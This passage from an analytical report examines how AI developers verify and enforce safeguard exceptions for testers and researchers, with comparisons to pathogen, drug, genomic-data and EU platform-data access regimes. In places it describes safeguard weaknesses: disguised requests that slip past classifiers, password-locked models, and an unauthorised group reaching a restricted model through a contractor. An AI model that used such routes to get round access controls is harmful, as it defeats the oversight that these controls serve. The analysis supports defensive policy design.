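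A small invited group will also miss more flaws. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the testers fail for unrelated reasons, three would all miss it about 34% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 3% of the time. Adding testers helps less if a company picks people with similar training and methods.

The company doesn't need to vet testers for most tests that leave the safeguards on. These testers use a model that the public already has, so a safe harbor for everyone who follows the rules would add little risk. The company does need to vet testers who need lowered safeguards, or whose success would itself reveal something catastrophic, such as how to make a pathogen.

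Even then, the company can set the security requirements without choosing the testers. An independent body could choose from the qualified testers and pay them out of a common fund, consistent with Kalkar and colleagues' aim of separating who pays from who evaluates. The company could ask for a delay in publication while it fixes a flaw and for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to suppress the conclusion.

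Recent laws only partly ensure independent testing. A California law of September 2026 creates an official designation for independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In Europe, signatories to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* must use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Requiring outside testers does less good if companies can still hire ones they expect to be lenient.

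## How are applicants verified and approvals enforced?

A company that grants exceptions rarely meets the testers, biologists or security staff it approves. It judges them from documents, registry entries and a selfie. For example, a small penetration-testing firm might want Red Team Access to Claude. Under Anthropic's programme rules, updated on October 6, 2026, an owner or administrator of the firm's account applies through an online portal. She verifies her identity and the business, supplies evidence of the firm's work, attests to its security controls and accepts the terms. She can't edit the application after submitting it, and an approval covers only the organisation account she applied from. Anthropic then has to judge whether her identity is real, whether she speaks for the firm, whether the work is what she says it is, and whether anyone else could get into the account.

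### Is the applicant a real person?

Anthropic requires applicants to show a physical government ID, such as a passport, and may ask them to take a live selfie with a phone, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It doesn't accept photocopies, mobile driving licences or student cards. A specialist company, Persona, runs the check. OpenAI also uses Persona and considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

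Online checks of this kind usually use software to test whether the document is genuine, whether its photograph matches the selfie, and whether the selfie shows a live face instead of a mask or a screen (liveness detection). The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for each of these three tasks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, and set limits on how many impostors a system could let through.

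| Test | Systems in the trial | Systems within the limit for impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine document | 7 | 2 |
| Matching face, against demographically similar impostors | 16 | 7 |
| Live face, where the user has to do something | 6 | 3 |
| Live face, where the user does nothing | 12 | 1 |

Document checks did worst. One system accepted 13.8% of the fakes, and another accepted more than 10% while rejecting over 97% of genuine IDs, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Some systems do much better. Microblink, a vendor, reports in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that its own system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine IDs.

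Face matching was more reliable, but the median system made 11 times as many errors when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the only no-action liveness system within the limit still accepted 1.7% of attacks. The department didn't name the vendors, so these figures show the range of performance on the market but can't be attributed to Persona.

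It would be a mistake to multiply the three error rates together. A forger puts his own photograph on the fake passport, so his face matches and is live, and only the document check stands in his way. Someone with a stolen passport has a genuine document and must beat the other two tests. Retries matter as well, and Anthropic allows several. One of the two document systems within the limit accepted just under 5.7% of fakes. If each attempt were independent, a forger with three tries would get through about 16% of the time. In the invented example used earlier to weigh benefits against harms, approval stopped being worthwhile at about 9%. (Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated failures ought to attract attention.)

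A malicious applicant can pass an identity check simply by showing their own genuine passport. Wybitul therefore expects ID checks, which cost less than $2 per user, mainly to deter misuse and give investigators a record if something goes wrong.

Companies also make mistakes in running the checks. By late 2026 OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and told the holders to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

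### Does she speak for the organisation?

Anthropic asks a business for its legal name, address and registration number, which help establish that the company exists. An owner or administrator of the account must submit the application, using an email address at the company's own domain if it has one. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it.

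Anyone can copy a registration number from a public register, so the main obstacle for an impostor is proving control of the organization's accounts. A dishonest administrator can do this, as can an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account. A front company can pass every step without faking anything, because it is a real company.

Banks have been verifying customers for longer than AI developers have. Under "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules, US banks must form a reasonable belief that they know who each customer really is, and must check lists of known or suspected terrorists. For riskier customers, they may also trace the people who ultimately own the business and search the news for links to crime. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, suggests similar vetting for users of dual-use models. *Asymmetry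 by Design* (2025) would add background checks on the named staff who get access, and would let a third party run the process.

AI companies have adopted part of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes platforms tying each request to a verified account, and distinguishes this from "full regulatory KYC". Anthropic doesn't ask firms to prepare a list of their owners, though it may look into ownership itself. That check would expose a careless front company, but an intelligence service could probably find a respectable owner for its front.

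### Is the stated work legitimate?

Shah and colleagues divide an access review into a user policy, which covers identity and trustworthiness, and a use-case policy, which defines the uses that deserve access. The developer writes the use-case policy by working through possible attacks and weighing benefits against drawbacks. An applicant then submits a statement of intended use, much as scientists submit dual-use protocols to an institutional review body. The developer checks over time whether the applicant's requests fit that statement.

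The use-case policy is much harder to apply. A passport can confirm an applicant's identity and a registry can confirm that her company exists, but she is the only source for what she plans to do, and she may change her mind after approval.

Reviewers therefore look for evidence of past legitimate work. A certificate such as the OSCP, an offensive security qualification, shows that the holder can break into a computer. It is evidence of legitimate purpose only if honest testers are more likely than criminals to hold one, and a criminal who does hold one is more dangerous than average. A report from an earlier security test is more relevant, but the applicant has blacked out the client's secrets, which are also the details a reviewer could have checked. A client reference is stronger evidence, as long as the reviewer finds the client's phone number independently.

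Anthropic is right to make in-house teams confirm that each test is authorised, since authorisation separates a test from a crime. But Anthropic receives only a general promise at the start, and its list of evidence doesn't include approvals for individual tests.

Shah and colleagues also suggest screening the applicant's past queries for a record of safe use, which would take an attacker some time to fake. But an honest newcomer has no history, a customer with zero data retention has no stored queries to screen, and a criminal can buy someone else's account along with its history.

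A reviewer can only estimate from this evidence how likely an applicant is to be legitimate. A company that approves people on this basis relies on monitoring to catch the ones it misjudged.

### Is the account secure?

An attacker who takes over an approved account doesn't need to fool a reviewer. Because identity checks link a person to an account only once, login protection has to keep working after approval.

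A hardware security key is a small device that stores a secret and never releases it. At each login, the website sends a random number, and the key signs it in a way that is tied to the site's address. A signature captured by a fake login page therefore won't work on the real site, although a stolen password would.

OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until October 1, 2026 to register at least one such key. A login credential stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. During registration, the key must send signed information about its model, and OpenAI rejects two models by name. Members who switch the protection off can lose access and must then verify their identity again. Those who lose their keys can use a saved recovery code, but they must wait 48 hours, and support staff can't bypass the process. This makes recovery harder for members, but it also prevents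 a thief from gaining access by deceiving support staff.

Anthropic sets stricter conditions for organisations at higher access tiers. For Red Team Access, the testing firm attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on and malware protection. Anthropic can enforce some conditions itself. For example, its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings for API keys (the passwords that software uses) meet the tier's rules. For background checks, Anthropic relies solely on the firm's attestation.

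OpenAI requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through its API to list the IP addresses their requests will come from. For the riskiest models, *Asymmetry by Design* envisages secured terminals inside controlled facilities.

These measures don't stop malware on a tester's laptop from sending requests while she is logged in, or a colleague from borrowing her hardware key and using it in her place.

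### What honest applicants give up

Wybitul warns that tying real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. The requests themselves can be sensitive, since a security team's questions reveal where its systems are weak and a drug company's reveal what it is developing.

Persona stores the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, so someone who steals Anthropic's logs doesn't automatically get them. But Anthropic's staff can open the records when they need to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic uses the records to confirm identity and meet legal obligations, not to train models. Both companies must answer valid legal demands.

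Other applicants can't get through the checks at all. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Biometric Update notes that stricter verification can shut out people who lack the right documents or technology. In an earlier round of the government's trials, accuracy also depended on which state had issued the ID and which phone the person used, as Biometric Update reported. For professional certificates that some countries don't issue, Wybitul proposes working with regional authorities and approving people manually in the meantime. (The accepted documents don't settle every question either. A driving licence usually doesn't prove nationality, which the US order of June 2026 turned on.)

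Cryptography could in principle let a researcher prove a credential without giving her name. Her university would sign a digital statement that she works in a certified laboratory. Her device would then produce a "zero-knowledge proof", a calculation that shows the AI company the signature is valid without revealing anything else in the statement. The company would learn that the request came from someone in a certified laboratory, and the university wouldn't learn what she asked. *AI Identity* (2026), which covers identity standards for AI agents, cites a survey of such proofs and a January 2026 draft on threats to decentralised credentials.

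Full anonymity would make it impossible to ban anyone. The usual solution is to give each user a fixed pseudonym for each service, so that the company can recognise and ban them without knowing their name. The university could keep a record of who is behind each pseudonym and disclose it under a court order. This brings back some of the surveillance risk, though fewer parties could identify users.

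The larger difficulty is that such a credential is only as reliable as the university's own checks, and it proves affiliation, which isn't the hardest thing to verify. It seems better suited to moderate-risk work, where the aim is to keep out casual impostors, than to the most dangerous requests. Anthropic, at least, is also not close to accepting one, since its identity check doesn't yet accept a mobile driving licence.

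### From approval to the first answer

On most products, an approval takes effect only after an administrator turns it on. In Anthropic's console, the administrator assigns it to a workspace (a separate area with its own members) other than the default one. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a role. At OpenAI, the owner of an organisation enables Daybreak for a named project, according to OpenAI's November guide, and the user must also turn it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the setting is off by default.

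Suppose the testing firm has been approved. Its administrator creates a workspace, adds the two testers, turns on Red Team Access and fixes any setting that doesn't meet the requirements. One tester logs in and asks for an exploit for a flaw in the firm's own test server. The system finds that her workspace has the exception and applies the safeguards for that tier, and the model answers. If she sent the same request from the firm's general workspace, it would be blocked as usual.

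Security engineers call this "least privilege", which means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task requires. It limits what can go wrong by accident. If the firm also runs a chatbot for its customers, the firm's exception doesn't extend to them. If a tester has the model summarise her email with the exception off, the normal safeguards apply to any malicious message written to steer the model.

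An approved user at OpenAI may still see refusals because she has chosen the wrong project, key, model or interface, or because a change can take 15 minutes to reach the system. Anthropic's smaller Team plans avoid this confusion, but only by giving the exception to every user on the plan.

### Filters, passwords and separate models

A developer can enforce an access tier outside the model or inside it. Anthropic does much of its enforcement outside, by adjusting the classifiers around a shared model. Shah and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which everyone uses the capable model and a permission check runs only when somebody tries to reach a dual-use capability. A developer can retrain classifiers quickly, but they have to run fast, so they are often less capable than the model they guard. An attacker may therefore find a way to disguise a request so that it gets past the classifier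 but the model can still interpret it.

Shah and colleagues describe an alternative in which the developer gives the public a model that lacks the capability and keeps the full version behind a separate, secured connection. If the developer removed the relevant material before training, a jailbreak can extract little from the public model. OpenAI's Cyber models are also separate, but its public models keep much of the same knowledge and depend on safeguards to withhold it.

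Training a separate model for every combination of permissions is expensive. A cheaper method puts the permission in the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. Anyone who learned the password, approved or not, would presumably get the stronger model.

### The design in "Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma"

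Wybitul's 2025 paper combines verification and enforcement in one scheme. Experts break a field into small pieces of knowledge. Work with a dangerous pathogen, for example, might be divided into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating the equipment. The experts rate each piece by how often it is used for harmful and for harmless purposes. The provider then decides what check, if any, each level of risk requires. In the paper's example, basic biology is open to all, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

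As the model writes an answer, the system classifies it and checks the user's credentials. If the category is clear and the credential is missing, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the category is unclear, it might answer but keep fuller logs and run an additional safety review. Unlike OpenAI's applicants, a biologist who was refused would know exactly what she lacked.

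The scheme depends on separating harmful steps from harmless ones, and Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless work also needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ingredients as well as finished weapons, which suggests that chemists can sometimes make this distinction. I doubt the scheme can rely on credentials as much as it does, since a biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle a pathogen safely but not what she wants it for.

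The paper's most original proposal concerns how to recognise the category. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces its errors, and this direction is called the gradient. "Gradient routing" confines the adjustments from chosen examples to a chosen part of the network. Wybitul would use it as follows:

1. The developer makes a model unlearn the restricted knowledge.
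2. It trains a new model to imitate the result, adding a small expert module for each category. Virology examples adjust only the virology module.
3. In use, the model activates that module whenever it needs virology.
4. A program outside the model notices the activation, checks the user's permission and stops the answer if she has none.

If a jailbreak kept the module switched off to avoid triggering the check, the model would also lose access to the knowledge the attacker wanted. Wybitul called this method entirely theoretical, and hadn't tested any of the three proposed ways of sorting answers (separate models, expert modules and classifiers) on the paper's risk categories.

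### What later experiments tested

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested confining knowledge to modules. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module made the model about as weak in that field as one that had never seen the material. One training run could support all 16 module combinations, whereas filtering the data needed five runs for five profiles.

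The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge with a little further training. The model was about as resistant to this retraining as models trained on filtered data, and far more resistant than one that had learned the material and then "unlearned" it.

The method did especially well when half the training data had no labels, which is closer to real conditions. The team scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a field's text equally well, so a lower score means better removal. On the switched-off fields, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered model 0.85.

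Still, 0.60 is well above zero. Some of what remains is probably general knowledge of language, which helps with any text. The test also measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone make a weapon. The separation widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the team hasn't confirmed that this trend continues in frontier models, or that the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily, there may be no method that can separate them.

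This experiment also leaves out half of Wybitul's mechanism. The operator chooses the modules in advance, so the model never triggers a check by activating one itself. That may well be the better design, since the system doesn't have to recognise dangerous requests. But an approved vaccine researcher would get the whole virology module, including the parts her project doesn't need.

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, tested whether such a lock holds. They froze existing models that use only a few of their many modules for each word, then added private modules trained to use software tools. Account data, which the prompt can't change, determines which set of modules may run. If this data is missing or malformed, access is denied. They tried 64 attack scenarios, including users who posed as administrators, and no private module ran in the 96 events that should have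 ended in denial.

The private modules raised scores by 5 and 21 percentage points on two tests and made almost no difference on a third. The restriction covers only these added skills, so everyone can still use the public model's existing abilities. Huang and Singh also assume that the service identifying the user is trustworthy. Anyone who stole an approved tester's login would get the private modules every time.

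## How do other fields give researchers restricted access?

Governments were giving selected researchers access to dangerous or private material long before AI companies began setting up exception programmes in 2025. In the United States, laboratories need federal permission to keep the most dangerous pathogens, and scientists need it to study drugs such as heroin and LSD. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, controls who can see the genetic data from many studies. In the European Union, approved researchers can now get internal data from the largest online platforms. The officials who run these systems have had to settle many of the questions that AI companies now face, and some publish figures on the results.

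| | Pathogens and toxins (US) | Schedule I drugs (US) | Human genomic data (US) | Platform data (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials approve | The laboratory, each person with access, and the listed work | The researcher, for named substances | The researcher and institution together, for a stated use | The researcher, for one project |
| Who decides | Health or agriculture officials, after an FBI records check | The Drug Enforcement Administration, with health officials judging the science | An NIH committee | A national regulator |
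| How long it takes | Sometimes years for a new laboratory | 105 days on average as of 2019; 30 or 45 days on a new fast route | Varies by committee | The regulator's review, then 15 days for the platform to object |
| What happens on breach | Suspension, revocation, fines or referral to the FBI | Suspension or revocation | NIH can suspend or end access | The regulator can end access |

### Dangerous pathogens

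The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, that could severely threaten public health or farming. According to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, an online edition of the federal rules current to August 2026, a laboratory needs a certificate of registration to hold any of them. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one site, named agents and named activities. The laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who enforces the rules and must be physically present rather than supervising by telephone or video.

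Everyone with access needs personal approval as well. The rules define access as the ability to get hold of an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if she never opens it. She can't apply on her own initiative. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that the laboratory's Responsible Official has to request the check. The FBI then searches its records for anything on a fixed list of bars, including:

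- a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- unlawful drug use;
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident.

Officials can also refuse someone whom an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. A rejected person has 180 days to appeal but stays barred in the meantime.

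At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations had approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, according to its annual report. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and the FBI's check ruled out 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. None were ruled out for links to terrorism. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

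It is hard to tell from these numbers how well the check stops malicious people, because those with a criminal record might not apply and laboratories might not put them forward. A records check can also find only what is on record, and the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had authorised access.

The wait for a new laboratory can be very long. Officials had 15 new applications to consider in 2024, and 12 of them dated from earlier years. Two had arrived in 2019. The programme approved one of these in 2024, and the applicant withdrew the other. (Some of the delay may be the applicants' own, because officials inspect the site and issue a certificate only once the laboratory meets every requirement.)

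A registered laboratory must get approval before it changes anything on its certificate. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments that needed its review, about four for each registered organisation. Research often changes direction, even in laboratories that have described their plans in detail, and 794 of these amendments added, changed or removed a description of the work.

The safety record is good. Since the select agent programme began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with these agents in a regulated laboratory, and there are no reported cases of illness or death among the general public. In 2024 laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory found the missing material, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. There were also 273 reported releases, which include spills and needlesticks,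 but nobody fell ill. Of these releases, 190 were at unregistered organisations, such as diagnostic laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample.

Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and suspended or revoked no registrations. But much of the evidence comes from the laboratories' own reports, and a bad actor would not report a theft. Bacteria also multiply, so someone could take a trace too small to show up in any inventory and grow more.

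Regulators sometimes shorten the list itself. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's inspection service, removed five pathogens, effective January 16, 2025. They included three species of *Brucella*, which cause disease in livestock and people and had been the agents that laboratories most often registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Removing them probably helped those laboratories more than any faster review could have.

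The Federal Select Agent Program depends on public money. A lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days in late 2025, but it still issued 88% of that year's inspection reports within 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

### Schedule I drugs

Schedule I, the strictest category in US drug law, covers substances that the government considers likely to be abused and without an accepted medical use. A scientist who wants to study one must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

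Health officials and the DEA share the decision. Health officials judge the merit of the research plan and the applicant's competence to carry it out. The DEA looks at the applicant's background, state licence and address, according to a July 2026 description by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Researchers pay $296. If the DEA finds grounds to refuse, it has 10 days to issue a formal order setting them out, and the applicant can demand a hearing, according to the regulation that FindLaw reproduces. Health officials must then give evidence for any objection they raised.

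The process has been slow despite those protections. BrainFutures' *Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment* reports an average wait of 105 days as of 2019 and says some researchers abandoned projects because of the obstacles. That figure is old, and BrainFutures campaigns for easier access. The DEA also used to require a separate registration for every research site, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025).

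In July 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made it easier to register to research controlled drugs, while tightening controls on fentanyl-like drugs. A faster route is open to research that a federal health, defence or veterans' department conducts or funds, and to research on drugs already cleared for clinical trials. Scientists already registered for Schedule I or II drugs send a notice and may start 30 days later. For those without a registration, the government must decide within 45 days. A single registration can now cover several sites if one institution controls them all and they are in the same city or county.

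The Act also lets colleagues at a research institution work under one scientist's registration. She must name them to the government and accept that anything they do with the drug counts as her own act if the DEA moves to suspend or revoke her registration. A pharmacologist whose assistant sells the samples could lose her permission to do research. This gives her a strong reason to choose assistants carefully, but it could also make her reluctant to take on people she doesn't know.

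When the government adds a substance to Schedule I, scientists already studying it can continue their research while they apply, provided they have a Schedule I registration and submit the application within 90 days.

The new rules have been slow to reach laboratories. The Attorney General missed a January 16, 2026 deadline for interim regulations, according to Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026). The group describes a researcher who tried the fast route and got no reply, and says local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law. The researcher had also filed an ordinary application.

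By the Act's first anniversary, the same group reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* that little had improved. Nothing in the DEA's list of rules and notices from July to December 4, 2026 appears to deal with the new research routes. The group opposes much of US drug policy, and one researcher's experience is weak evidence, but the missed deadline is on record. Some scientists may now legally proceed if the DEA doesn't reply, but few will want to start work with an illegal drug on the basis of an unanswered letter.

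### Human genomic data

NIH restricts genomic data mainly to protect the people it came from. A genome can identify someone even without a name attached, and the participants agreed only to certain uses.

A researcher and her institution apply together for restricted NIH data. Both must accept the terms of NIH's data agreement, and an authorized official signs for the institution. The data can be used only in ways the participants consented to. If they agreed only to diabetes research, for example, a team studying schizophrenia can't use their data, however good the team's reputation. An NIH Data Access Committee reviews each request.

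NIH relies heavily on attestation for security. Stricter requirements took effect on January 25, 2025, and COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, expected them to have a major impact on its members. Researchers must attest that any institutional system they use for the genomic data complies with NIST SP 800-171, a federal cybersecurity standard, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). Anthropic similarly relies on a testing firm's word that the firm has checked its employees' backgrounds. Attestation is cheaper than sending inspectors, but a careless institution may sign without knowing whether the statement is true.

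NIH also tightened its requirements for the repositories that hold the data, issuing security standards in September 2025. In December it proposed common rules on which data need controlled access and simpler rules for sharing genomes, and it took comments until March 18, 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

The forms themselves take relatively little time. PolicyRisk's *NIH Refines Genomic Data Sharing Online Tools* reports NIH's estimate that people spend 9,784 hours a year nationwide on all the forms and systems for submitting and requesting data, which is about the working time of five full-time employees. The estimate leaves out the cost of bringing a university's computers up to the new standard, which could easily be the larger burden for a small institution.

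### Data from online platforms

The EU system is the newest of the four and the only one in which a private company holds what researchers want. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to share internal data with "vetted researchers" who study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Researchers have been able to apply since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025).

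Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an independent regulator, rather than the platform, decides which researchers get access. Each EU country has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. Applicants submit their plans through an EU portal, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and make their results public free of charge.

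Approval covers a particular project. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the data must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the purpose of the research. The coordinator also decides how the researcher gets access. Letting someone analyse data on a secure system is much less risky than sending them a copy.

Once the coordinator sends a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, including trade secrets. The coordinator then has 15 days to rule on the objection. If a researcher later stops meeting the conditions, the coordinator can end the access, but must first let the researcher respond to its findings.

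This system is only a year old, so it has a short record. Its design is most relevant to people who test AI models, because an AI company has an interest in who tests its safeguards, just as a platform has an interest in who studies the harm it may cause. A biologist who wants help with a vaccine isn't investigating Anthropic, so there is less reason to take the decision about access away from the company.

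### Researchers without an institution

A researcher working alone could in principle register to work with select agents, since the rules allow an individual to hold a certificate. She would have to act as her own Responsible Official, set up a secure laboratory, write security and safety plans, and pass an inspection, and few people could afford this. The programme classes registered organisations as academic, commercial, private non-profit or one of two kinds of government body, with no separate category for individuals. For most scientists, the realistic way to get access is to work at a registered laboratory.

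Drug research is more open to individuals because the registration belongs to the scientist, who still needs an approved research plan, authority under state law and secure storage for the drug. The faster registration route introduced in 2025 is harder to use without an institution because it requires a federal grant or a drug in clinical trials, and most independent researchers have neither. Colleagues can share a registration only within a research institution.

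A researcher without an institution can't get NIH's genomic data, because an institution must sign the access agreement. In Europe, she can't get a platform's internal data without belonging to a research organisation, but the Digital Services Act has an easier route for data that is already public on the platform. The European Commission (2025) notes that researchers at non-profit bodies can use this route, so a university post isn't essential. They must still be independent of commercial interests and meet the other conditions.

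Whether individuals can get access without an institution mostly depends on what officials need the institution to do. NIH needs an organisation that can secure a computer system and answer for a breach, while the DEA can inspect one person's locked cabinet. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is similar in that individuals are eligible for defensive work but not for the tier that covers attack tools. The EU's split also suggests that AI companies could compromise by opening an exception to individuals where the extra help is modest and requiring an institution where it is dangerous.

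### What AI companies can borrow

The closest match to an AI safety exception is approval for a defined piece of work. A pathogen laboratory's select agent certificate lists its approved activities, and OpenAI's biology programme limits customers to the activities in their application. Narrow approvals can create a lot of administrative work, as laboratories' certificates needed 794 changes in one year. If AI companies want narrow approvals, they need a way to amend them within days, or scientists will write vague applications to avoid having to ask again.

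AI companies could also make approvals transferable, as the select agent programme does. Someone approved at one laboratory can work at another without a new FBI check, because the programme gives each person a permanent number that the second laboratory can look up. A security researcher who wants access from both Anthropic and OpenAI has to satisfy each company separately. A shared record of identity checks would save time, though a mistake in it would affect every company that relied on it.

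The protection for drug research already under way would also be useful for AI. The researcher who complained on OpenAI's forum about new blocks after GPT-5.6 arrived had no grace period in which to apply. A company could let verified customers continue their existing work for 90 days after it tightens a restriction, unless the danger is too great to wait.

### Where the analogy fails

It is harder to know who is using an AI model than who is handling a pathogen, because people can reach a model from anywhere, while a pathogen is kept in a room that an inspector can visit. The FBI won't begin checking a foreign scientist for select agent access until she is in the United States with a valid visa. By contrast, the researchers whom Anthropic cut off in September 2026 had been able to disguise their location.

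Remote access also benefits the provider, because an AI company can end it within minutes. A laboratory that loses its registration still has its anthrax, and officials have to trust it to secure the samples and follow their instructions. An AI company can't take back answers it has already given, however, just as the operators of a genomic database can't retrieve copies that users have downloaded.

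AI use also involves far more tasks to review. A registered laboratory averages about four approved amendments a year. A team of ten scientists who each sent a model 40 requests a day would send 100,000 over 250 working days, and any of them could move into a subject that no reviewer considered. No committee could review every request, so most of the checking has to happen automatically while the person is working.

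An AI provider can see far more of a researcher's work than select agent officials can. Those officials depend on inventories, inspections and reports from the laboratories, and a forgotten logbook entry can look like a missing vial. An AI company can record every prompt and answer unless it has promised a customer not to. This makes it more reasonable to approve someone on incomplete evidence, at least for projects where causing harm would take many requests and the company could notice in time. But the logs don't show what a scientist does in the lab afterward.

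Finally, public law governs the other systems. A drug researcher can demand a hearing, someone who fails the pathogen check can appeal, and a platform has to accept researchers it didn't choose. An AI company sets its own rules and can change them quickly. Unlike a DEA official who approves a registration, the company may also gain a paying customer from each approval.

A company's refusal also covers only its own models. A biologist whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI the same day or download an open-weight model, while a scientist who is refused by the DEA can't lawfully get the same drug from another supplier.

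## Are institutions safer holders of exceptions than individuals?

AI companies reserve their most permissive tiers for organisations, much as NIH gives restricted genomic data only to researchers affiliated with an institution. The policy assumes that an organisation is less likely than a lone researcher to misuse an exception or lose control of it, which is true of some organisations. An institution can impose checks that a freelancer doesn't face, but it also gives many more people access to the exception, and an AI company has little way of knowing whether the checks work.

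### The case for each

An institution can stop a dangerous project before anyone asks a model about it. A virologist who wants to alter a pathogen usually has to persuade a biosafety committee, and a bank's testers need permission from whoever runs the system they plan to attack. These people know the work far better than a reviewer at an AI company. Colleagues may also notice when someone starts asking about a virus unrelated to their project. If something goes wrong, the institution has records, security staff who can close accounts, and someone who can be reached at any hour. It could also lose contracts and licences, which gives it a reason to prevent misuse.

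Reviewing an institution is also efficient. Anthropic could find out a lot about an organisation by spending 30 hours on its application. If the application covers 75 testers, that comes to 24 minutes each, which would be too little time to find out much about a freelancer.

An individual's exception, however, has only one user, whose identity the company has checked. An institution mostly chooses its own users. Anthropic lets an approved organisation add people from its named team without a new application, so the company may have seen a freelancer's passport but not the passports of most testers at a bank. If six people in a laboratory share a login, no one can tell from the logs which of them asked about a toxin.

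Outsiders can also gain access through institutions. In April 2026 an unauthorised group got into Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by using that member's access and details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training company Mercor. It had reportedly used the model ever since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Identity checks on applicants would not have stopped the group, because its members did not have to apply.

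The main weakness of individuals is that nobody supervises them. A freelancer who is in debt or furious with a software company has no manager to notice. She is also easier to impersonate, because a criminal needs only one convincing identity rather than a registered company with a website and clients.

A dispute between Microsoft and a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse illustrates the danger. Over about a month in spring 2026, the researcher published six unpatched Windows flaws without warning, along with code for exploiting them. Attackers have since used three of them, according to *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It* (Paganini, 2026). The researcher says Microsoft had ignored earlier reports. Another flaw, which gives an attacker full control of a Windows computer, followed in August. TechSpot reported that Microsoft threatened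 to sue, then backed down after criticism from the security community.

An employer might have restrained this researcher, or at least noticed the grievance. But Nightmare Eclipse is a pseudonym, and a verified holder of an exception wouldn't have the protection of anonymity. The case is a better argument against anonymous access than against granting exceptions to individuals.

### What independent researchers find

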